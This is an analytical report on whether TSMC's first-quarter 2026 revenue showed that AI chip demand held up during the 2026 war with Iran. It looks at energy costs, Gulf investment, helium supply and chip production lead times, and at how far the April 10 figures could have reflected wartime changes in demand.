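# TSMC's first-quarter 2026 revenue as a test of AI demand during the Middle East war

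## What TSMC reported on April 10, 2026, and why the war mattered

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker and the main manufacturer of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. On April 10, 2026, it reported that revenue for January through March had risen 35% from a year earlier, and that March revenue alone had risen 45%. Six weeks earlier, the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. Energy prices had climbed, and investors were asking whether big technology companies would slow their spending on data centers. Bloomberg took TSMC's figures as a sign that demand for AI chips had held up, at least in the first weeks of the war.

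TSMC's revenue is an appealing test of AI demand because the company makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a fall in demand should show up in its sales. How reliable the test is depends on what TSMC sells, who pays for it, and how far ahead buyers have to commit.

### TSMC and the buyers of its AI chips

TSMC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. Since its founding in 1987, it has sold no chips under its own name, so that it never competes with its customers. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC counts 534 customers and 12,682 different products. Its market share depends on how the market is defined. TSMC puts its share at 40% of what it calls "Foundry 2.0", which also includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that manufacture their own designs (except memory chips). Among companies that do only contract manufacturing, its share was 73%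 in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate that Quartz (2026) cited.

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs; others are custom chips designed for a narrow set of tasks. TSMC counts both kinds as high-performance computing (HPC), a category that also includes processors for personal computers, consumer graphics chips, server processors and networking chips. HPC made up 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and smartphones 29%. Accelerators alone made up only a "high-teens percent" of the year's revenue, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on January 15.

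Less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025 came from AI accelerators. That share had probably grown by the spring of 2026, because TSMC expects accelerator revenue to grow more than twice as fast as total revenue between 2024 and 2029. The figure also somewhat understates AI's share of revenue. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, pointed out on the January call that networking chips count as "non-AI" although AI data centers need them. Even so, a large part of TSMC's revenue has nothing to do with AI, and a good season for phone sales can raise the total.

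TSMC's direct customers for accelerators are chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia became TSMC's largest customer overall in 2025, ahead of Apple. The Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue at about 19%, or NT$726.9 billion (New Taiwan dollars), up from 12% a year earlier. TSMC's accounts list only a "client A" and a "client B", so naming Nvidia is an inference, though a safe one. A Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) posted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki identifies client A from a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia had become TSMC's top customer. Nvidia's purchases alone roughly equal TSMC's revenue from its whole accelerator category, which also includes sales to AMD and Broadcom, so some of what Nvidia buys must fall outside that category.

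The largest end buyers of the designers' chips are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and data-center companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta). Those four had set aside US$650 billion for AI spending in 2026. TSMC calls the cloud companies its "customers' customers", and by January they were asking TSMC directly for manufacturing capacity. TSMC was about to commit between US$52 billion and US$56 billion to factories and machines in a single year, and when an analyst asked whether AI demand was real, Wei replied that he was "also very nervous about it". He had spent three or four months questioning the cloud companies and came away satisfied, partly because they were, in his words, "very rich".

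In March 2026, wartime worries about AI demand centered on whether the hyperscalers would still be willing to build data centers. TSMC's revenue measures payments further up the supply chain, from chip designers for finished manufacturing work.

### Why investors watch the monthly figures

Taiwan requires its listed companies to publish revenue every month. The Financial Supervisory Commission's *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013) gives the deadline as the 10th of the following month, whereas companies have 45 days after a quarter ends to file a full quarterly report. American chip designers and cloud companies report only quarterly, so TSMC's monthly revenue is one of the first hard figures available outside the industry. Three monthly figures add up to the quarter's revenue before TSMC presents its results. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram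 says the April, May and June reports "effectively preview the second quarter".

News coverage already treated these totals as a sign of AI spending before the war. In January, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Go-To Chipmaker TSMC Sees Revenue Top Estimates* described the previous quarter's sales as "reinforcing hopes of sustained global AI spending in 2026". The worry then was an investment bubble. By April the war had added a second worry, and TSMC's quarterly revenue was again taken as reassurance.

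What investors give up for the speed is detail. The monthly figure is a single unaudited total for the whole company.

### The release of April 10

TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$415.19 billion for March, up 45.2% from March 2025 and 30.7% from February 2026. Revenue for January through March was NT$1,134.10 billion, up 35.1% from the same months of 2025. TSMC did not break down revenue by customer, product or process node (a generation of chipmaking technology), so the release contains no figure for AI chips. The company also did not comment on demand or mention the war in the release.

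By April 10, TSMC had already published its revenue for January and February. Those figures come from its *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026), the running table on its investor website.

| 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January | 401.26 | +36.8% |
| February | 317.66 | +22.2% |
| March | 415.19 | +45.2% |
| January–March | 1,134.10 | +35.1% |

Investors had known TSMC's January and February revenue for weeks. Those two months totaled NT$718.91 billion, or 63% of the quarter, so only the March figure was new on April 10. March revenue was 30.7% higher than February's, but February was a weak month, and March was just 3.5% above January.

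One benchmark for the result was consensus, the combined forecast of the analysts who follow a company. Bloomberg's average for the quarter was NT$1.12 trillion, while Reuters used a figure of NT$1.125 trillion, which the data company LSEG drew from 20 analysts. TSMC beat both by roughly 1%. It had already reported January and February revenue, so the whole surprise came from March. An analyst who expected NT$1.125 trillion for the quarter and had kept up with the monthly reports was in effect expecting about NT$406 billion for March, and TSMC delivered about 2% more. That was a good month, but the surprise was far smaller than the 45% growth rate might suggest.

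The other benchmark was TSMC's guidance, its own published forecast. On January 15, TSMC (2026) forecast first-quarter revenue of between US$34.6 billion and US$35.8 billion. It gives revenue guidance only in US dollars, so the comparison depends on the exchange rate. Reuters converted the quarter's revenue to US$35.71 billion, inside the range, while TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on April 16, put it at US$35.9 billion, slightly above. The date of the guidance is more interesting than the small overshoot, because TSMC published the forecast, whose midpoint implied 38% growth in dollar terms, more than six weeks before the war began.

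### The war up to April 10

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran answered with missiles and drones and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, through which nearly one-fifth of the world's oil and natural gas supply passes. After almost six weeks of fighting, Washington and Tehran accepted a two-week ceasefire, announced late on April 7 US time (April 8 in Taiwan). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *As a Strait of Hormuz Standoff Grows* (2026), Iran announced within a day that it had closed the strait again. When TSMC published its figures on April 10, the strait was still shut and peace talks were about to open in Pakistan. The truce lasted longer than the planned two weeks but broke down in July.

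The war began on February 28 and covered 32 of the quarter's 90 days, so the 35% figure mostly reflects the period before the first strike. The 45% figure for March bears most directly on the war, if any figure in the release does, because March was the only month of the quarter that fell entirely within it.

### How Bloomberg and Reuters read the figures

The Edge Singapore ran Bloomberg's report under a headline that presented the matter as settled, "war fails to dent demand for AI chips". In the article itself, *TSMC's sales beat estimates after war fails to dent demand*, Wu wrote more cautiously that the revenue increase was "suggesting" that global demand for AI chips "remained intact during the first weeks of war". The Taipei Times printed nearly the same text the next day, with the same hedge.

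Readers tend to remember the headline, which is a flat statement about cause and effect with no limit in time. Wu's sentence covers only the first weeks and treats the sales as a clue. She then looked ahead, writing that the report "may help quell concerns" that a prolonged crisis would dampen demand for AI data centers and for gadgets like the iPhone. This is the most ambitious of the three claims, even with its "may", because it uses sales from one month of war to address fears about a long war. It also groups data centers with phones, which fits a total with no breakdown, but strong phone sales could have hidden weak AI sales in that total, or the reverse.

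A photo caption on The Edge's page goes further than Wu did, attributing to TSMC the claim that revenue rose "on robust demand for AI chips". TSMC's April 10 release gives no reason for the rise, though the company gave a similar explanation on April 16.

Wu also quoted Charles Shum of Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Shum expected a strong quarter because of sustained demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer chips, which go into AI accelerators and networking equipment, and because the US dollar had risen against the New Taiwan dollar. The dollar's rise has nothing to do with demand. Shum also wanted to hear from TSMC's managers whether disruption to chemical or energy supplies could put pressure on its factories and profit margins later in the year, so the Bloomberg article itself left the war's effect on TSMC partly unresolved.

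Reuters was more confident about the cause of the growth and more cautious about the war. Blanchard, Hung and Lee (2026), in *TSMC's first-quarter revenue surges as AI interest propels sales beyond market forecasts*, attributed the growth to "unabated interest" in AI applications, though they noted that TSMC itself had not elaborated. They also reported that the war was raising energy costs and threatening the supply of chipmaking materials, and that analysts thought this could force companies to delay investment in AI data centers. They treated this as a risk that had yet to play out and did not conclude from the strong sales that the war had left demand untouched. This seems safer, although their explanation for the growth has no more support in the release than Bloomberg's does.

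Reuters added two pieces of evidence from outside the release. Over the previous 30 days, all of them after the war began and while the strait was closed, analysts had raised their forecasts for TSMC's April-to-June revenue by 2.3%, to a record NT$1.2 trillion. They did so because capacity for making advanced AI chips was scarce, which reflects supply as much as demand. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that builds more of Nvidia's servers than anyone else, had also reported a 30% rise in its first-quarter sales. This offers some corroboration from elsewhere in the supply chain, but it is a sales total for the same three months, so any delay between orders and sales would affect it in a similar way.

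TSMC's shares in Taipei closed up 2.3% on April 10. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the market closed before TSMC announced its figures, so the rise was not a reaction to them.

Nobody disputes the figures, and Bloomberg's reading of them has some support, since AI chips are TSMC's fastest-growing business and March was a very strong month. But strong sales are evidence against a fall in demand only to the extent that a fall would have reduced those sales by March 31. If a hyperscaler had decided in the first week of March to buy fewer AI chips because of the war, it is far from obvious that TSMC's revenue for that month would have been any lower.

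## How the war could have reduced AI chip demand or supply

The war could have reduced both customers' orders for TSMC's chips and the company's ability to make them. It raised energy prices, brought attacks on data centers in the Gulf and reduced Gulf funding for many AI projects, any of which could have reduced orders. It also blocked most of Taiwan's usual supply of helium and some of the natural gas that fuels its power stations, which could have reduced TSMC's output.

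TSMC's revenue depends on both demand and supply. If it had fallen in March, the total alone would not have shown whether hyperscalers had stopped ordering or a factory had run short of helium. A rise is easier to interpret because it requires both orders and working factories, so growth of 45% suggests that neither had yet failed badly. But most of the possible damage would have taken time to affect TSMC's sales.

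### Dearer electricity for data centers

Oil generates little of the world's electricity, so natural gas matters most for data centers. After the closure of Hormuz held up shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%, according to *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI published on the same day as TSMC's figures. More expensive gas raises electricity prices, which makes some planned data centers no longer worth building. Their developers order fewer servers, Nvidia and its rivals need fewer chips, and TSMC eventually loses orders.

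American data centers largely avoided the rise in gas prices. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at full capacity before the war, so foreign buyers could not buy more of its gas. Epoch AI found that American gas prices had stayed stable, and a disproportionate share of AI data centers are in the United States.

In *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two*, a March column carried by The Star, Bloomberg Opinion's Parmy Olson wrote that the hyperscalers were at risk because their US$1.15 trillion buildout relies on cheap energy, and gas supplies about 40% of the power for American data centers. Her argument depends on American gas prices rising, and by early April they had not. In Fierce Network's *Iran conflict puts global data centers at risk*, the analyst Jack Gold inferred from soaring oil prices that power bills would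 rise "around the globe", also without showing that American gas would become more expensive. He did raise a good question about who would pay if bills rose, since a cloud company with long-term contracts might have to absorb the cost.

The table estimates the yearly cost of running one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, to show how much a large rise in power prices would matter. A 30% rise is a reasonable size to try because Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, spoke in March of energy prices "jumping 30%".

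| Yearly cost per chip | Before | After a 30% rise in power prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Building | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Electricity | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Total | $10,000 | $10,300 |

The electricity figure comes from an estimate that Epoch AI cites. The chip's price of $40,000, spread here over an assumed life of five years, is a round number that Epoch AI uses to illustrate Nvidia's profit margins. *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (Zabelin, 2025), a note from the financial data company PitchBook, gives an average data center construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt. The note is labeled 2025 but dates from March 2026. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, its share of the building costs about $15,000, or $1,000 a year over 15 years.

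On these assumptions, electricity makes up a tenth of the total cost, so a 30% rise in its price adds 3%. Electricity's share would be smaller if the table included networking, staff and interest. As a rough check, an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, or over $15,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. If the owner's full costs were close to that, electricity would be about 7% of them and the same price rise would add 2%.

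Epoch AI thought that a 10–20% increase in total costs could be enough to stop some projects. In this example, electricity prices would have to double or triple to raise total costs that much. Even if power bills had risen by the full 70% that gas prices rose in Europe and Asia, total costs would have gone up by only 7%. That could still hurt the "neoclouds", smaller and newer AI cloud companies that have thinner margins than Nvidia or TSMC and, in some cases, reportedly shaky finances.

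Data centers already in operation would almost certainly have kept running, because a chip that earns $15,000 a year is worth powering even if its electricity costs several times the usual $1,000. The war would have hurt planned data centers instead. Zabelin puts the construction of a large data center's shell at 18 to 24 months, and delays in connecting to the grid stretch the whole project to four to six years in major markets. A project canceled in March 2026, before construction started, would mostly have needed its chips in 2028 or later, so its cancellation could hardly have affected TSMC's March sales.

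### Dearer capital

Higher interest rates could have hurt chip demand more than higher power bills. The chip and its place in the building cost about $55,000 in the example above. If the owner borrows all of it, each extra percentage point of interest adds $550 in the first year, nearly twice what the 30% rise in power prices adds. A war that makes energy more expensive can push up inflation, and central banks may respond by raising interest rates or delaying cuts. If share prices also fall, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and its shareholders may become less willing to accept heavy spending.

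The largest buyers are partly protected from higher interest rates. Epoch AI points out that the hyperscalers fund their data centers from immense cash flows and a huge global bond market. Higher rates would affect a neocloud that depends on lenders much sooner than they would affect Microsoft.

Otto gave the clearest version of the financial worry. Swift reported for Reuters on March 31 that S&P Global put the four largest hyperscalers' prewar plans for AI spending in 2026 at about $635 billion, slightly below another estimate of US$650 billion. They had spent $383 billion the year before and $80 billion in 2019. Otto argued that persistently high oil prices could force the companies to revise those plans in the first and second quarters, because expensive energy hurts consumers and businesses and so threatens growth. She expected any such revision to bring a "really meaningful correction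 in all equity markets". That fall in share prices would make the next round of spending harder to fund.

This was a warning, and Swift noted that none of the companies had yet signaled a cutback. Big technology companies usually update their spending plans with their quarterly results, which come out in late April for the first quarter. Even on Otto's timetable, most of the bad news would have arrived after TSMC had closed its books for March, and the companies would still have had to reduce their chip orders to match their lower budgets.

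Olson expected the war to hurt data center owners more than AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers' revenue was growing fast (annualized, it was about US$25 billion at OpenAI and US$19 billion at Anthropic), and their business customers were unlikely to cancel. They could also postpone training new models, which uses the most energy, and concentrate on selling the ones they had. She thought Nvidia was perhaps the most exposed of all, because it depends on chip sales to hyperscalers and has no subscription income.

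If she was right, TSMC had reason to worry, because Nvidia is its largest customer and postponed training reduces the need for new chips. But she seems to distinguish too sharply between AI developers and hyperscalers. The developers rent much of their computing power from the hyperscalers, so the revenue growth that protects the developers also helps the hyperscalers fill their data centers.

### Gulf money

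Gulf governments and their investment funds had become important backers of AI at home and in the United States. Zabelin lists a US$25 billion partnership between Abu Dhabi's ADQ and Energy Capital Partners for American data centers and power, and plans by Dubai's DAMAC and the Saudi-backed DataVolt to invest about US$20 billion each. The war threatened this money because Gulf states could not ship most of their oil, which reduced the income they had to invest, and because they might have wanted to keep more of what was left at home or in safer assets.

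Olson cites projections of US$2 trillion in long-term pledges from the Middle East, while Epoch AI reports a total of up to $300 billion. Pledges cover many years and some never turn into spending, so the amount spent each year is a better guide to chip demand. Epoch AI puts it in the tens of billions of dollars, while worldwide capital spending on AI was heading toward $1 trillion a year. Losing all the Middle Eastern money would have reduced that total by only a few percent.

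The loss would have fallen unevenly, though. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly planning to go public, and Epoch AI thought billions of dollars of Gulf investment in them could be at stake. Olson's more insulated group therefore includes two of the companies with the most to lose if Gulf investors pulled back. Epoch AI considered Gulf funding the part of the AI supply chain that a long war was most likely to disrupt. It still concluded that the war would probably not derail the buildout of computing power, because the hyperscalers' own spending mattered far more. The exceptions were a dramatic escalation or a severe blow to the world economy, neither of which it tried to model.

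Gulf investors showed little sign of retreating in the first months. By March 12, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had said they did not plan to change their investment strategies. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman 2026), a Middle East Institute analysis dated May 22, reports that Gulf leaders were determined to press on and that the investment company Brookfield had confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Soliman draws partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who had good reason to sound confident, and he wrote during the truce that later broke down. Brookfield's decision is better evidence than the officials' assurances. Even if a fund had withdrawn in March, the gap would have appeared in a later round of financing, and TSMC would have been affected only after the borrower went without the money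 and bought fewer chips.

### Attacks on Gulf data centers

In early March, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain and disrupted cloud services. According to Soliman, this was the first time military action had interrupted a major American technology company's services. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Its first stage is a 1-gigawatt cluster on a campus that is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts.

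Zabelin saw the strikes as the start of a pattern. Large data centers concentrate valuable computing in a few visible places, and they depend on transformers, cooling equipment and cables that an attacker can damage without touching the servers. Replacing a high-voltage transformer can take months. He concluded that governments and investors might reconsider where they put tens of billions of dollars. If investors build elsewhere, however, TSMC's chip sales may only be delayed.

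The direct damage to chips was small. Epoch AI describes the sites that were hit as ordinary cloud facilities without AI hardware, and any servers that Amazon had to replace would have added slightly to demand. Cancelled projects were the larger risk to demand. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were planning a combined 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing, according to Soliman, but most of that was years away. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, because its economies make up only about 2% of world output.

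In November 2025, the US government approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and Olson thought the war had made that sale more uncertain. In Epoch AI's illustration of Nvidia's margins, Nvidia pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, about $10,000 for a chip it sells for $40,000. At that rate, the whole deal was worth at most $700 million to TSMC, or 2% of one quarter's revenue. Nvidia could probably have sold the chips elsewhere anyway, because other buyers were short of them.

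Gulf projects did pause on the American side. Soliman found that the hyperscalers had mostly gone quiet about their plans in the region and that some were waiting to see how the war would end. He expected work to pick up quickly once they knew more. His case for the region's safety rests partly on its air defenses, which by May 6 had stopped about 93% of 2,201 Iranian ballistic missiles and 95% of 5,208 drones. About 400 missiles and drones still got through, and data centers are large, fixed targets.

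### Helium and chemicals

Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and as an inert gas. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan says that another nonreactive gas such as neon could do the job but might cost 10,000 times as much. Qatar normally produces about 30% of the world's helium and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian drone attack also reduced production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex.

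Taiwan was unusually dependent on Qatar. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, an analysis for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reports that Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases there in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. No other major buyer was as exposed. (Rare gases are a group that includes neon and argon as well as helium.)

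Olson expected the loss of helium to hurt chip production, and wrote that output could take months to recover fully. Epoch AI thought an interruption of AI chip production unlikely, though its author admitted to knowing less about helium than about energy. The effect depends on how much of the remaining helium chipmakers can get. By one estimate, the semiconductor industry uses 24% of the world's supply. If 30% disappears, the remaining 70% is still almost three times what chipmakers need, and they can afford to outbid most other users because helium is a tiny part of the price of a chip. However, helium bought in America would still have to be shipped to Taiwan, and experts warned The New York Times that the logistics could be difficult.

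On TSMC's April 16 earnings call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said the company bought specialty chemicals and gases, including helium and hydrogen, from several suppliers in different regions and had safety stocks. He expected no near-term effect on operations, but did not say how large the stocks were or how long "near-term" was. His account seems at first to conflict with Taiwan's 88% dependence on Qatar for helium. TSMC may have spread its purchases more widely than other Taiwanese companies, or some of its suppliers in different regions may have been getting their helium from the same source.

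Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS reached a similar view before the call. In a note quoted in AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026), they predicted "limited disruption from tight helium supply on TSMC's production". They also expected AI spending to "stay insulated, barring a protracted conflict", because demand from cloud companies was still strengthening and the war had so far only added uncertainty about the economy. The forecast depends heavily on that condition, but the passage AFP quotes does not define "protracted".

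How soon a helium shortage would reduce TSMC's sales depended on how much helium it had in stock. South Korea said it had enough to last through June, and if TSMC's position was similar, its first-quarter sales were not at risk. Once stocks ran low, output could have fallen within weeks, much faster than a cancelled data center would have reduced orders. TSMC would probably have cut AI chip production last, to save helium for its most profitable products.

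For chemicals, the concern was more about price than supply. Huang warned that certain chemicals and gases were likely to become more expensive, which might reduce TSMC's profitability, but said it was too early to quantify the impact. Higher input prices reduce profit before they reduce revenue. If TSMC had passed them on to customers, its revenue would have risen, which is another reason not to use revenue to measure how well the company was coping with the war.

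### Gas for Taiwan's power stations

A power shortage could have stopped TSMC faster than anything else. Taiwan has to import its gas by ship, and according to Epoch AI, it gets around 30–40% of its electricity from gas. Olson puts the Middle East's share of Taiwan's fuel at about a third. If the same share applies to gas, Middle Eastern gas generated roughly 10–13% of Taiwan's electricity, more than the 8% or so that TSMC uses.

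Higher electricity prices were not the main danger to TSMC's chip production. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of the company's revenue. TSMC's operating margin was 58% in the first quarter of 2026, so it could have paid double for power and still kept more than half of its revenue as operating profit. Epoch AI estimated that prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip factories. For comparison, the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could push European gas to almost four times its prewar price.

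Rationing was the more serious possibility, because a factory cannot buy electricity that the grid does not have. Epoch AI suspected that Taiwan would cut off other businesses before chip factories. It also thought that Washington might secure gas for Taiwan because AI chips are strategically important. Both points are plausible, but they are guesses about what governments would do in an emergency. Taiwan's government said that an unnamed "major" gas-producing country had assured it of supplies.

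On April 16, Huang told investors that he expected no near-term disruption because the government had secured enough LNG through at least May and was working on further supplies and backup power. The announced supply covered only about six more weeks. If later cargoes had failed to arrive, the damage would have come in the second quarter, after TSMC had published its March figures.

### Whether a shortage reached TSMC's factories

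Helium remained scarce into the summer. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported in June that the Japanese gas supplier Nippon Sanso had announced that it would raise helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July. China restricted its own helium exports on July 10. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) interpreted this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the supply risks to ease quickly.

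Taiwan found other sources of helium, and by mid-July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Epoch AI's argument would predict this, because the gas still existed and chipmakers could pay to redirect it.

TSMC's own results show no sign of a shortage. In the transcript of the July call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), managers do not mention helium, gas supplies or the Middle East. That omission alone would be weak evidence, but second-quarter revenue was also at the top of the company's guidance. Huang attributed part of an improvement in profit margins to fuller use of the factories, which would be unusual if they were short of gas or power.

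Third-quarter results were similar. On the October 15 earnings call, Huang reported revenue above the top of the guidance range, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call"). TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7% to 66.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) links the fall to larger shipments of 2-nanometer chips, which are less profitable while production is new. In July, TSMC had forecast a margin of about 66% for the same reason. The actual margin was slightly higher, so a large hidden cost from more expensive chemicals and gases is unlikely.

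The helium shortage affected some chipmakers. In November, with about 30% of the world's helium still cut off, Marketplace reported that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker much smaller than TSMC, had restricted its allocations. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

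## How much of the quarter's revenue was settled before the war

A fall in orders, unlike a shortage of helium or power, would have taken months to affect TSMC's revenue, because the company records a sale only at the end of a long production process. Well before the war, TSMC had started making the AI chips it sold in March 2026, and customers had ordered them even earlier. A wartime fall in demand could have reduced March revenue only if customers had refused or postponed chips already in production.

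### From forecast to sale

Wei told investors on TSMC's January call that chip designers now start working with the company at least two to three years before they order, because manufacturing has become so complex. TSMC plans its factories around what designers and cloud companies tell it during those years. Talks about a chip sold in March 2026 therefore probably began in 2023 or early 2024.

Those talks do not commit anyone to buy. In its annual report for 2024, quoted by the newsletter TechSoda, TSMC says its customers "generally do not place purchase orders far in advance" because chip designs change quickly. Some do pay early to reserve capacity, and TechSoda puts these prepayments at NT$291.1 billion for 2024, about a tenth of TSMC's revenue that year.

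Nvidia orders its wafers (the silicon discs that each yield dozens of AI chips) about nine months before it delivers a finished product. Huang gave Chinese reporters that figure in July 2025, according to Engineering Review. The nine months probably include some assembly work after TSMC delivers its part.

TSMC builds the circuits on a wafer layer by layer. In October 2021, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the processing time at about three months for 5-nanometer wafers and much longer for 3-nanometer ones. A 3-nanometer wafer passes 30 to 35 times through machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and many other steps are also more complicated. Wei told investors at the time that 3-nanometer production would begin in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023. TSMC has had years to improve both processes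 since then, but these figures are still a reasonable guide. The three-month figure matters most here because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the 5-nanometer process.

To turn a finished wafer into AI accelerators, TSMC tests it and cuts it into processors, which takes one to four weeks, and then mounts the processors next to stacks of fast memory using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components allows about eight weeks for this packaging, final assembly and testing. Epoch AI assumes that the wafer is finished about ten weeks before the designer sells the accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Elsewhere it estimates that the processors are made roughly 16 weeks before shipment. The two estimates agree if the 16 weeks are counted from the middle of the three months of wafer processing and the ten weeks from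 the end.

Under the rules in its 2025 accounts, TSMC records revenue when a customer gains control of the chips, generally on delivery to a place the customer has chosen. Orders, prepayments and half-finished wafers add nothing to revenue before then.

Customers pay later, typically within 30 days of the invoice. A customer that ran short of money in March could have accepted its chips and paid late, and TSMC would still have counted the sale. There is no sign that this happened on any scale. TSMC reported on its April call that it took 26 days on average to collect payment, the same as in the previous quarter.

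### A chip sold on March 16

Suppose TSMC recorded the sale of an Nvidia chip on March 16, 2026. If TSMC bills Nvidia for the wafer as soon as it is ready, as Epoch AI's model assumes, work on the chip began three months before the sale. If TSMC bills for the packaged chip, work began about ten weeks earlier than that. The accounting rule allows either, so the table gives both.

| | Sale of a finished wafer | Sale of a packaged chip |
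|---|---|---|
| TSMC starts the wafer | Mid-December 2025 | Early October 2025 |
| TSMC finishes the wafer | Mid-March 2026 | Early January 2026 |
| TSMC records the sale | March 16, 2026 | March 16, 2026 |

The wafer went into production at least ten weeks, and possibly almost five months, before the war began. A 3-nanometer wafer would have started earlier. Nvidia must have reserved the capacity by the time production started, and it probably ordered the wafer in the summer of 2025, judging by Huang's nine months. That estimate may be too early, because Huang was talking about restarting a product Nvidia had stopped making, and a repeat order for a chip already in production could be quicker.

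The estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If a customer decided after February 28 to order a new wafer, TSMC would have had to make and sell it within 31 days for the sale to count by March 31.

TSMC's inventory gives a rough check on how long its chips take to make. At the end of March, it held 80 days' worth of inventory, up from 74 in December. If all of it were unfinished wafers, and costs built up evenly during production, the average wafer would be halfway through and the full process would take about 160 days. The true average production time is shorter, because the inventory also includes raw materials and finished goods, and TSMC was building up stock for its new 2-nanometer process. But 80 days of inventory would be hard to explain if TSMC could make a chip in a few weeks.

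By the same arithmetic, if a customer had told TSMC on March 2 to stop starting new wafers, the first missing sales would have come in early June for finished wafers and in mid-August for packaged chips. Investors would have seen the difference in the monthly reports of July 10 or September 10, at least three months after the April 10 report, and only if TSMC had found no other customer for the capacity.

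### How little was new on April 10

TSMC could estimate its first-quarter sales well when it published its guidance on January 15, because it had already started the 5-nanometer wafers it would finish in March and had finished most of the wafers for the accelerators it would package by then.

TSMC's guidance came to NT$1,093 billion to NT$1,131 billion at its assumed exchange rate of NT$31.6 to the dollar. Subtracting the NT$718.91 billion reported for January and February leaves NT$374 billion to NT$412 billion for March. Actual March revenue was NT$415 billion, less than 1% above the top of that range. Currency movements barely affect the comparison because the quarter's average exchange rate was almost exactly what TSMC had assumed.

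A result slightly above guidance is not unusual for TSMC. The company also slightly beat its forecast in the last quarter of 2025, before the war. Wei joked in January that TSMC "used to be conservative" in its projections.

Going by the LSEG consensus that Blanchard and colleagues reported, March revenue was only about NT$9 billion higher than expected. TSMC sold an average of NT$13.4 billion a day in March, so the surprise was about 16 hours of sales. It could have come from a few large deliveries that arrived on March 31 instead of April 1. By Bloomberg's slightly lower consensus, the surprise was about one day of sales.

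Investors had learned much more about demand for advanced chips in January, before the war. According to the market news service Newsquawk, analysts had expected first-quarter revenue guidance of US$33.2 billion. The midpoint of TSMC's forecast was US$35.2 billion, and that US$2 billion surprise was about seven times the one on April 10.

TSMC could still have missed its January forecast if customers had refused chips in March, so the April figure's value as evidence depends on how easily they could have done that.

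### How a cut could have shown up sooner

TSMC counts a sale on delivery, so a customer can reduce TSMC's revenue for a month by taking chips later. The customer could also cancel part of an order, press for a lower price or ask TSMC to hold unfinished wafers. Any of these could have affected the March total, even though TSMC had started the wafers in 2025.

TSMC's contracts with its largest customers are not public, so it is hard to know what they would have had to pay to leave. According to the 2024 annual report, once a customer has met the terms of its agreement, its prepayment is either refunded or credited against later bills, as TSMC and the customer agree. A customer that has paid in advance therefore has a reason to keep buying, but TechSoda's extract from the report does not set out a penalty for leaving.

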